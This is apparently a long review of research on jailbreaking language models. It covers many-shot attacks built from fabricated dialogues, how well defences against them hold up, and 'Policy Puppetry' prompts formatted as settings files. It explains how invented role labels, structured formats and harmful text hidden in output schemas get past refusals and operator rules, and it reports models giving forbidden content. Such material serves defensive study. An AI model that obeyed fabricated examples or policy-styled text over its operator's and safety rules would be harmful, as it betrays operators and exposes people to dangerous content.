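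The researchers examined a model's internal activations to find out how it processes unfamiliar labels. They used 1,000 ordinary conversations to find the direction in the activations that separates a user label from an assistant label. Then they relabelled other conversations so that "banana" marked the user and "orange" marked the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for "banana" and "orange" came to resemble those for real user and assistant labels, respectively. This happened even when the conversation opened with an assistant message, which at first made the model mix up the two labels.

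The model inferred who was speaking from the pattern of the conversation, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the source of a passage largely by its style. Forbidding users to insert official assistant messages therefore offers limited protection, because an attacker can invent a conversation without them.

### Is this ordinary in-context learning?

Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack works the same way as harmless in-context learning. They gave the base version of Anthropic's Claude 2.0, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, examples from six ordinary tests of logic, general knowledge and common sense. Its performance followed power laws on these tests too.

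If many-shot jailbreaks work through the same process that lets a model learn from ordinary examples in a prompt, that process will be hard to remove. A model that didn't follow a long series of harmful examples might also fail to follow a long series of invoices or translations that a user wanted it to follow. Both effects follow a power law as examples are added, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause, because many different processes produce power laws.

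The researchers also asked whether a simple mechanism could produce such a curve. Their starting point was the induction head, a part of a language model that continues repeated sequences. It looks for an earlier place where the current token appeared and copies what came next. In their simplified model, a single component of this general kind reads a summary *v*ᵢ of each example and passes on the average:

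*h*ₙ = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

The rest of the model answers the final question using only this average. As the attacker adds examples, *h*ₙ settles towards a fixed value, and its typical distance from that value shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Errors in opposite directions cancel out on average, so what remains depends on the square of the distance, which is proportional to 1/*n*. The average chance of success therefore approaches its limit like this:

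chance of success ≈ limit + constant / *n*

This is a power law with α = 1, but it fits the measurements only loosely. The simplified model always gives the same exponent, whereas Anil and colleagues found that α varied with the size of the language model. They left it to later work to test whether real models contain such a mechanism, so the derivation shows only that averaging over examples could produce a power law.

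### The Bayesian argument

A year before the many-shot experiments, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proposed treating a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Safety training makes the badly behaved component very unlikely, but not impossible. Each sentence in the prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text.

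Suppose the odds that the book club's assistant gives away endings start at one to a million, and each example in the prompt is ten times more likely to come from an assistant that gives them away than from one that doesn't. The odds are even after six examples and a thousand to one in favour after nine. If training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only three more examples to reach the same odds.

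Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. If *w* is the initial weight of the badly behaved writer, there is a prompt that makes the model behave almost as badly as that writer, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β measures how much evidence an average sentence provides, and ε is how close the model must come to the bad behaviour. The important term is log(1/*w*), which grows slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer. The required length is infinite only if *w* is zero, meaning that training has removed the behaviour altogether.

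The proof also extends to conversations. An aligned model will probably refuse at first, and its refusals are evidence that the text comes from the well-behaved writer, so the attacker has to supply more text to outweigh them. This may be why asking again after each refusal worked poorly in Li and colleagues' experiment.

To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. They estimated that about three sentences would change the original's behaviour, and the actual number was similar. But disagreeableness is a mild fault, and the retrained copy was a stand-in for the badly behaved component that the theory assumes is inside the original.

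In Wolf and colleagues' measurements, sentences from the disagreeable copy gave the safety-trained model about five times as much evidence as they gave the version without that training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right text.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the model's output is a mixture of two text distributions different enough to tell apart, and that the model updates correctly on the evidence in its prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues use a similar mixture to prove that a small number of examples can be enough to override safety training, so their proof has similar weaknesses. Neither result shows that a real model behaves this way.

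The simplest version of the theory also predicts the wrong curve. Suppose the formula's value again starts at 20 and each example adds one unit of evidence. The value would fall to 10 after 10 examples, 0.7 after 20, and almost zero after 30. In the invented power-law case, it is still 3.7 after 30 examples and 1.25 after 256. An ideal reader would give every independent example equal weight, but each additional example has less effect on a real model.

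*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the theory to allow for this by assuming that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If it grows with the square root of that number, for instance, four times as many examples provide only twice as much evidence. The probability of the unwanted behaviour then rises slowly, passes a tipping point near 50%, and levels off.

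The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples, using yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and the belief that life has no meaning. They also added a vector associated with each persona to the model's internal activations. In their theory, the vector changes the model's starting point and the examples then add evidence, so the vector should move the tipping point by a predictable amount. On results the researchers had held back, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

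That is better evidence than a well-fitting curve alone, because the researchers intervened in the model and predicted what would happen. However, they tested their predictions on held-out strengths of the same vectors, not on new kinds of behaviour. The main results also come from a small model giving one-word answers, and a reply full of instructions might follow a different curve.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares a Bayesian formula with the power law and two other curves, using seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on both harmless and harmful tasks. The average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168 (lower is better), and most of the differences could have been due to chance. In small models the researchers had trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first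 5%. They conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

The Bayesian formula is still useful because its parameters can be interpreted. Arora and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned the model into an assistant. That training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples both versions reached the same probability. The model seems to have kept its ability to relearn the behaviour from the prompt.

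### Harmful examples or sheer length?

All these theories are based on the assumption that the content of the examples weakens a model's refusals. But the length of the context alone may weaken them, which is a version of the accumulation hypothesis. This possibility matters more as context windows grow. The median advertised window among the 2026 models listed in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) is 1 million tokens, enough for roughly 3,000 examples of the length that Anil and colleagues used.

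In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and then asked one of 50 clearly harmful questions. They mainly tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

Harmless questions and answers often jailbroke models as well as harmful ones did, and on the Llama models they worked better. Repeating a single harmless exchange also worked, as did meaningless placeholder text on some models. When the researchers filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, success depended mainly on the total length rather than the number of examples.

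The earlier theories may still account for the effect of the number of examples. Arora and colleagues' small models learned faster from longer examples, so 128 long examples may provide as much evidence as 2,048 short ones. But example length cannot explain why harmless text worked, because harmless text provides no evidence of a harmful assistant.

This may be because every prompt in these comparisons also contained a malicious instruction, which was a jailbreak in its own right. With an ordinary, safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, although attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. The experiment therefore shows that long filler can make another jailbreak more effective, but it is much weaker evidence that filler is enough by itself.

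With the malicious instructions, the success rate also rose at first as prompts got longer, then fell, then rose again near the maximum length. A power law with a positive slope can't produce that pattern. One possible reason is that models generally get worse at using very long prompts, which could affect their ability both to follow the malicious instruction and to recognise a harmful question.

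The two studies also disagree about whether mixing topics helps. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage, while Anil and colleagues at Anthropic found that it could decide whether the attack worked. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference, since they used public datasets and Anil and colleagues generated new material. If an attack works best with examples unlike anything in a model's safety training, public datasets would be a poor test of it.

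The most informative comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. Before that training, harmful examples made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests and harmless examples did not, as the theories predict. Afterwards, harmful examples were less effective and harmless ones more effective. Llama 3.1's developers had reported training it to resist many-shot attacks. That training may have taught the model to resist long runs of harmful examples without making it safer in long prompts generally.

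This would explain how both studies could be right about the models they tested. A direct test would keep the ordinary instruction, final question and prompt length the same, and change only whether the examples were harmful. Repeating it at several stages of safety training would show whether resistance to harmful examples and resistance to long prompts develop together.

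## Which defences have been tested against many-shot prompts?

A many-shot prompt gets stronger as the attacker adds examples, so a defence that stops a prompt with 50 examples may fail against one with 500. Testing at a single prompt length can't show this, and researchers have to measure how the defence changes the attack's success rate as the number of examples grows.

### Intercept and slope

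In the power law that Anil and colleagues fitted, *C* sets the intercept and α the slope. If the floor *K* is zero, an attacker who wants to reach a target value *v* needs this many examples:

*n* = (*C* / *v*)¹ᐟᵅ

The invented case from earlier had *C* = 20, α = 0.5 and a target of 1.25, which takes 256 examples. Here is what two imaginary defences would do to that number, and what happens if the attacker adds a second jailbreak that halves *C*:

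| Defence | Examples needed | With a second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 64 |
| Doubles *C* | 1,024 | 256 |
| Halves α | 65,536 | 4,096 |

Examples in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts are roughly 340 tokens long. At that length, 1,024 examples take 350,000 tokens and fit easily in a window of 1 million, while the 65,536 examples would take about 22 million. Halving α may be much harder than doubling *C*, so the table doesn't show which defence is more worth pursuing. But a higher intercept only delays the attack until context windows grow, whereas a slope of zero would make extra examples useless. Raising the floor would also limit the attack, since with *K* = 2 the typical probability of the harmful reply could never exceed about 14%.

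The last column shows how combining attacks can undo a higher intercept. Anil and colleagues added a competing-objectives jailbreak to a many-shot prompt, and harmful replies became more likely at every prompt length tested. Adding a string of characters found by computer search helped the attack a great deal when the prompt contained no examples, but much less when it contained many.

### Training the model to resist

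Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several stages of ordinary safety training, which included supervised learning from sample conversations and reinforcement learning from rewards. Training made the model less likely to give a harmful reply when the prompt had no examples, so the intercept rose. But added examples still helped the attacker about as much as before, and the floor did not change noticeably.

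Reinforcement learning can also change how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible replies, which might raise the intercept without making the model safer. The researchers imitated this change by adjusting the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and found that this effect explained only a small part of the rise.

They then trained models on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples. The supervised version mixed harmless and harmful questions and answers in every combination but always ended with a harmless reply, so that the model would learn to answer properly whatever came before. The reinforcement learning version replaced the usual harmful requests with many-shot prompts and penalised harmful replies. In tests with up to about 30 examples, both versions raised the intercept and left the slope largely unchanged.

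Anil and colleagues conclude that this training would not protect a model against arbitrarily long prompts. They extrapolate from 30 examples, but the power law held for hundreds in their other experiments.

Experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest why the slope is so hard to change. They trained small models on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning made the models much less likely to produce text from the other four sources before seeing any examples, but it barely changed what they had learned about those sources, so examples could bring them back. Suppressing the sources properly took more training, and larger models needed more of it. The largest model had only 114 million parameters, so the trend may not continue in commercial models.

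Meta reported a much better result in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It fine-tuned its models on examples of safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations, and says this neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness. However, Meta used an internal benchmark, gave no slopes, and did not measure false refusals on harmless many-shot prompts. Its published comparisons focus on the largest, 405-billion-parameter model. Outside researchers have since jailbroken the 8-billion-parameter version with 48 examples or fewer.

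*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested its method against attacks that included many-shot prompts combined with a computer-optimised string. The method gave the best average protection across the attacks, but this average can't separate effects on the slope from effects on the intercept.

Newer models resist the plain version of the attack. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), harmful examples in an ordinary question-and-answer format never worked on GPT-5.4, but the same content succeeded 58% of the time when the researchers presented it as a different kind of task. Training may have taught the model to recognise the format without stopping it from learning from the examples.

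### Removing fake role tags

An attacker with access to the raw prompt can put a model's real role tags around the fabricated exchanges so they look like genuine earlier turns. A provider can strip those tags from the user's text before the model reads it. The attacker then has to invent labels, such as "Reader" and "Helper" in the book club.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery, who had also worked on the original study, combined this defence with fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 4,000 training examples, including ordinary conversations, number puzzles and many-shot attacks that ended with a proper reply. Half the attacks used real role tags, and the rest used random invented ones.

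They tested the model on three sets of harmful questions and on ordinary questions where the examples showed an assistant insulting the user. The attacks contained 48 examples, or 28 in the third set. These are the shares of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate:

| Test set | Original model | Original, tags removed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
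| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Removing the tags was enough to stop the attack from eliciting answers to harmful questions, but not from eliciting insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this defence worked partly because a small model has trouble interpreting unfamiliar labels. A larger model may interpret them better. On Claude 2.0, changing the labels seemed to make the attack more effective.

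Fine-tuning also flattened or slightly reversed the slope on three of the four test sets, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. On the first set of harmful questions, the slope fell by more than half. From the remaining slope, the researchers projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treated this as beyond the model's context window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues tested models from the same family with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

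Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues failed because their training included invented tags. Prompt length could also explain the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 examples for harmful questions and 65 for insults, then tested with no more than 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. The fine-tuned Llama may have learnt to resist only prompts of the lengths it trained on. A test with several hundred examples would show whether the slope stays flat.

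This is the closest any of these defences has come to flattening the slope without harming ordinary in-context learning, but there is little evidence that in-context learning is unharmed. In the only direct test, the model had to label the digits in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even, with up to 64 examples and no instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original, but its training had included number puzzles specifically to preserve this ability, so the result may not extend to translation or to copying the layout of an invoice.

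The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on a standard conversation test barely changed (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's replies in real conversations as better in 53% of cases, and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied training set would fix this.

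Their failed attempts also suggest that the attack is closely tied to ordinary learning from examples. They tried adding vectors to the model's activations to mark who was speaking, but these either had no effect on the attack or also disrupted normal in-context processing. Another method, which also trained the model to predict the fabricated assistant's harmful replies, flattened the slope remarkably well. They abandoned it because the model might have learnt to give such replies itself.

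### Adding refusals and warnings to the prompt

A provider can also add text to the prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0 against attacks of up to 205 examples. In one, they put 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the user's prompt. In the other, they warned the model before the prompt, and more briefly after it, that the question might be a trick but might also be harmless.

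Against an attack with 205 examples, the refusals reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while the warnings reduced it to 2%. The pattern was similar with shorter attacks. Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to keep adding refusals to match the length of the attack.

Some summaries attribute the 2% figure to a classifier, probably because Anthropic's blog post about the study gives it as an example of methods involving "classification and modification of the prompt". The full paper describes only the fixed warnings and doesn't measure how they affected usefulness. A model warned before every question about a possible jailbreak could refuse more harmless requests or give less weight to a user's genuine examples.

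Position in the prompt may explain why the warnings did so much better than the refusals. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one harmful question followed by a refusal to many-shot prompts with 32 examples, and varied its position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time without this addition, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the attacker's question.

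They compared this defence, called SafeEnd, with ten refusal examples inserted in the prompt, using requests from HarmBench:

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary version of harmful fine-tuning. As they increased the number of examples from 1 to 16, the model's activations for the same harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar shift in Crescendo conversations. In Chen and colleagues' account, each example acts like a small training step, and the added refusal pushes the other way:

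total shift ≈ shift from the harmful examples + shift from the refusal

If the shift from harmful examples keeps growing while the shift from the refusal stays fixed, enough examples should eventually overcome the refusal, much as they overcome a higher intercept. Chen and colleagues respond that a refusal shifts the model much more than a harmful example does, because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's activations. In their tests, the attack success rate stayed at about 4% or lower from 32 to 256 examples. However, they did not measure the probability of harmful replies, which could still be rising with more examples even while the success rate stays low.

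The paper also gives inconsistent attack success rates for the undefended models. For Qwen with 32 examples, the rate is 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another, where it reaches 39.5% only at 256 examples. The rates for defended models are so much lower that the main result probably holds, but an independent replication would help.

SafeEnd's measured drawbacks were small. It added about 0.05 seconds per request on Llama, lowered scores on seven tests of ability by at most 0.7 points, and raised Llama's refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 9.0% to 9.2%. Two of the seven tests used long documents, but none measured whether a model could still learn a task from a long series of examples. Chen and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew that a refusal would follow the question.

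Instructions at the start of the context seem to become less effective as the context grows. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a protective system prompt worked well in short contexts, but in long ones the model did worse than with no system prompt. Interventions applied to the model's activations at every token kept working. Ackerman and Panickssery's vectors had failed, but they marked who was speaking, whereas some of the interventions in *Constitutional adapters* pushed the model directly towards refusing.

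### Giving the model more time to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect that the examples conflict with their instructions. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Neither model had been trained against the attacks in the study.

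In one experiment, the models had to solve mathematical problems and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker filled the block with examples that gave wrong answers, such as 42 for every question. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, success approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. For some kinds of wrong answer, a little reasoning helped the attacker, probably because the model needed it to work out the pattern.

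The results for harmful requests were less encouraging. Many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests, but up to 25% after the researchers reworded them, and longer reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because people often disagree about whether a reply to these requests breaks the rules. Their explanation is plausible, and it implies that the defence works less well for the many real requests where the rules are unclear.

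Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust when attackers could see the reasoning. The provider also pays for the extra computation, while attackers pay little to add examples.

### Limiting the length of the context

Anil and colleagues write in Anthropic's blog post that shortening the context window is the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely. They preferred to look for solutions that would let users keep the benefits of long inputs.

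The context window would have to be very short to stop the attack altogether, because ten examples or fewer can be enough on some models. A window that small would rule out long documents and large programs, and would remove much of the benefit of ordinary in-context learning.

A looser limit could still be useful alongside safety training. In the invented case, a 32,000-token window holds about 94 examples, which give the harmful reply a typical probability of 13%. If training doubled the intercept *C*, that probability would fall to about 1.6% in the same window. Raising *C* therefore helps more when the window is short, although a second jailbreak that halved *C* would bring the probability back to 13%.

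A provider can also keep the long context window and screen the input. The input classifier in *Rapid Response* (2024) blocked every plain many-shot prompt in the tests. But a filter that looks only for harmful examples could miss the long harmless filler that Kim and colleagues used to strengthen other jailbreaks.

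## Why do models obey text formatted as a policy file, and what stops it?

A policy-file prompt needs neither a long conversation nor hundreds of examples. The best-known version, Policy Puppetry, comes from HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems. The company's announcement, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), reports shortening the prompt to about 200 tokens. That is shorter than one example exchange in Anil and colleagues' longest many-shot prompts.

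### What HiddenLayer demonstrated

A policy-file prompt imitates a settings file, but according to McCauley and colleagues, it can take any format that the model can interpret as policy.

In one demonstration, the researchers built a healthcare chatbot whose system prompt told it to answer every request for medical advice with a fixed apology. A policy-file prompt got it to give the advice anyway. Safety training does not generally forbid medical advice, so the prompt only had to override the operator's instruction.

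In other demonstrations, McCauley and colleagues got models to produce content that safety training does forbid, such as instructions for making weapons. They did this by combining the policy file with role-play and, for some requests, altered spelling.

HiddenLayer's table lists 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, and marks the attack as effective on every one. It says the attack needed minor adjustments to the prompt for three models with stronger reasoning (o1, o3-mini and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro). The only evidence is this table and screenshots of harmful replies from seven models. HiddenLayer gives no success rates and does not say how many requests it tried or how often.

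A "yes" may therefore mean that the attack worked nearly every time or only once. Chouldechova and colleagues' repeated requests showed how little one success can mean. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. With 100 replies to each harmful request and no jailbreak, a judge model found at least one success for half of the requests.

HiddenLayer concludes that models cannot monitor themselves and that companies need additional security tools. The screenshots are good evidence that the attack sometimes worked, but HiddenLayer sells such tools and has little reason to publish a low success rate. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* attributes the findings to HiddenLayer and adds no test of its own.

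### Independent measurements

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) used HiddenLayer's published template as a comparison in *Strong but Brittle*, a study of open reasoning models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the template succeeded on 1.4% to 6.3% of the requests in four benchmarks, but on 28.5% of those in HarmBench. The HarmBench rate was almost the same on the larger gpt-oss-120b, at 28.9%.

The HarmBench result probably has more to do with the benchmark or the scoring than with policy files. Another attack in the comparison, which doesn't use a policy file, also did much better on HarmBench (20.9%) than on the other four benchmarks (5% to 9%).

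The researchers also used a classifier to score how specific and harmful each reply was, from 0 for a refusal to 100. These are the average scores for Policy Puppetry on four of the benchmarks:

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | CatQA | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.8 | 11.8 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 24.2 | 21.0 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 21.7 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 32.8 |
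| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 39.7 | 37.9 | 41.1 | 39.6 |

The attack works better on some models than on others. But the comparison doesn't include direct requests to the last three models, which might have answered some of them without a jailbreak.

Chen, Han and colleagues also used the template as published, whereas HiddenLayer adjusted its prompt for the more resistant models. OpenAI released gpt-oss about four months after HiddenLayer's announcement, so it could have trained the model on the template. The low scores therefore show that a model can resist the published prompt, but not that it would resist a rewritten one.

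Evidence from 2026 is less direct. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares four families of attack. Static templates, the family that would include Policy Puppetry, did worst against both models. They succeeded less often than the next-weakest family, one-shot persuasion, which worked in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. But these results cover whole families of attacks, and a single template could do much better than its family's average.

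### When is a file an instruction?

Suppose a member of the book club pastes a settings file into the chat, and one line sets the reply language to French. If the member then asks about a novel, they probably want the answer in French. If they instead write that their e-reader won't load the same file, the line is just part of what they want fixed, and a reply in French would be a mistake.

A model has to work out from context whether the text in a pasted file is an instruction or data, because it should obey some files but not others.

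The assistant also has to work out whether the user is allowed to give the instruction. Members can choose the language they read in, so replying in French does no harm, even if the assistant mistakes the file for the operator's settings. If another line in the file permits spoilers, the assistant should still reply in French but keep the ending secret, because members cannot lift the ban on revealing endings. A policy-file attack succeeds when the model accepts both lines.

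The three main explanations for why a model might obey text formatted as a policy file are that it infers authority from the text's appearance, that its safety training included too few structured inputs, and that the attack succeeds mostly because of its role-play and altered spelling.

### Does looking official give text authority?

McCauley and colleagues say models obey text formatted as a policy file because of how they learn from instructions and policies in their training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) suggests how this could happen. Much of that data consists of conversations with labelled roles, in which the assistant almost always obeys the system prompt, so the data reinforces a ranking of those roles even when nobody designed it to.

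In such conversations, only the text under the system tag looks like a system prompt. A model could therefore learn to obey text because of its tag, its appearance, or both, and it would behave the same way in training.

Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on how text looks when they identify their own reasoning. Another of their experiments more closely resembles a policy-file attack. They had an agent summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to leak a file. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it across 212 templates, some of which simply stated that the command came from the user.

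The researchers then measured how closely the model's internal activations for the command resembled those for genuine user text. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the resemblance was weakest and 70% when it was strongest. A false statement about who is speaking can evidently have some of the same effect as a real role tag.

This supports the idea that presentation can give text authority, but the attacker in that experiment imitated a user, not a policy. Ye and colleagues also found that whether the model represented text as part of the system prompt depended mostly on how early the text came in the context, and that inserting real system tags made no difference. This makes the explanation less certain for text that imitates a system prompt. If the finding holds generally, a model may not represent a policy file that arrives late in a conversation as a system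 prompt, however official the file looks.

Their classifiers could test this explanation. If it is right, the model's internal representation of a policy file in a user's message should resemble that of system text, and the files with the closest resemblance should succeed most often.

### Does structure itself weaken refusals?

The second explanation is that models can read structured text but learnt to refuse mainly from ordinary prose, which is a case of mismatched generalisation. The best test would be to send the same request in different formats.

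In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind to find out why models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot, but only 3% of the same requests when its context also contained an agent's instructions and tool descriptions.

Developers usually describe tools in JSON. To test whether the format mattered, the researchers rewrote the descriptions as plain text with the same information. In another version, they kept the JSON but replaced the meaningful words with made-up ones.

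They then measured how well the model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones along its refusal direction, the direction associated with refusing in a normal chat. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat padded to the agent's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
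| Agent, tools in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent, tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent, JSON with made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Using plain text instead of JSON restored between half and four-fifths of the lost separation, while keeping the JSON but removing the meaning restored little or none. Extra length had only a small effect.

To test whether this change in the activations causes unsafe behaviour, Pan and colleagues calculated the average difference *d* between a model's activations with JSON and with plain text. They then subtracted it while Llama was responding to harmful requests with the JSON still in its context:

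*h*′ = *h* − α*d*

Here *h* is the original activation and α is the strength of the correction. With α = 4, refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. With α = 8, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable, so the method isn't a practical defence. The experiment does show that the change caused some of the harmful behaviour, at least in this one small model.

The JSON in this experiment came from the operator and granted no permissions. Structure can therefore weaken refusals without any claim to authority, which the first explanation cannot account for. The experiment can't show how much a policy file gains by also claiming authority.

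Pan and colleagues suspect that training models to use tools teaches them to associate this format with taking action. This explanation differs slightly from a gap in safety training, because the format itself would make the model more likely to act. Under either explanation, adding harmful requests in structured formats to safety training should help.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025) found in *BreakFun* that both structure and wording contribute to the success of an attack that presents a harmful request as a programming exercise. The full attack succeeded 94% of the time on three open models. Replacing the suggestive names in the code with neutral ones reduced this to 66%, and removing the code structure reduced it to 35%. The attack depends on asking the model to imagine running code, and they say that formats such as JSON and XML are outside its scope, so these percentages do not apply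 to policy files.

Other studies change several things at once. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) puts harmful questions into seven increasingly constrained formats, most of them multiple-choice. It concludes that restructuring a request can change whether a model answers safely, but the formats also differ in how firmly they instruct the model and how much detail they request. M2S packs a conversation into one structured prompt, which removes the turns as well as changing the layout. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) does not test commands disguised as JSON or XML, though it lists them among the important cases it omits.

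### How much do role-play and spelling contribute?

According to *policy puppetry* (2025), an engineer's notes on a HiddenLayer webinar, the company's staff said that most real uses need neither role-play nor altered spelling. They said role-play sped up the search for a universal prompt, and altered spelling helped that prompt work on more models.

Most of those uses probably resemble the healthcare chatbot, where the attacker only has to overcome an operator's rule. All the published prompts for forbidden content included role-play. HiddenLayer's claim may be true of operators' rules but not of safety training. HiddenLayer published no success rates for the policy file alone in either case.

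Role-play helps other jailbreaks. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025) reports that removing the character and setting from its prompts generally lowered success on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, but on Gemini in Chinese, including them may have made the attack less effective. Role-play therefore probably accounts for some of Policy Puppetry's success with forbidden content, but measuring how much would require testing the parts of the prompt separately.

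A researcher could run that test simply by writing every request in eight versions, one for each combination of the policy format, the role-play and the altered spelling, including none of them, and giving each version the same number of tries. The results would also show whether the parts work better together than their separate effects suggest.

Structure currently has the best experimental support of the three explanations, although the evidence comes from tool descriptions. Authority is plausible and could add to the effect of structure.

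### Harmful requests in output schemas

Some structured text does control a model's output, unlike a policy file, which only imitates such a control. Many services let a developer supply an output schema that the reply must follow, such as one requiring a city and a temperature for a weather app. As the model writes, software blocks any token that would break the schema.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* that attackers can put harmful requests in the schema, where filters that check only the user's message will miss them. Their strongest attack had average success rates of 94.3% to 99.5% across five benchmarks on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

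These results don't explain Policy Puppetry, because software enforces the schema whether or not the model treats it as authoritative. The attacker also needs access to the schema, which an ordinary chat window does not provide.

Checking the schema for harmful text stopped most attacks of the simplest kind. On GPT-4o, it cut their success rate from 96–100% to 3–17%, depending on the benchmark. It barely affected the strongest attack, which splits the request between the message and the schema so that neither looks harmful alone. Even when GPT-4o checked both together, that attack succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% without a defence. Providers therefore have to check the schema along with the message, but they also need other defences.

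### Training models to rank instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank instructions by who gave them. A model that had learnt this ranking perfectly would treat the book-club member's file as the member's own words, so it would reply in French and refuse to reveal the ending.

OpenAI researchers proposed the method in 2024. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), they defined three levels of authority, generated artificial conflicts between them, and trained GPT-3.5 on those conflicts. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports that the original work showed this training helps models handle such conflicts.

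McCauley and colleagues describe Policy Puppetry as the first attack since this training was introduced to defeat nearly all leading models. Their table supports the weaker claim that the training did not make those models immune. It can't show whether the training made the attack less likely to succeed.

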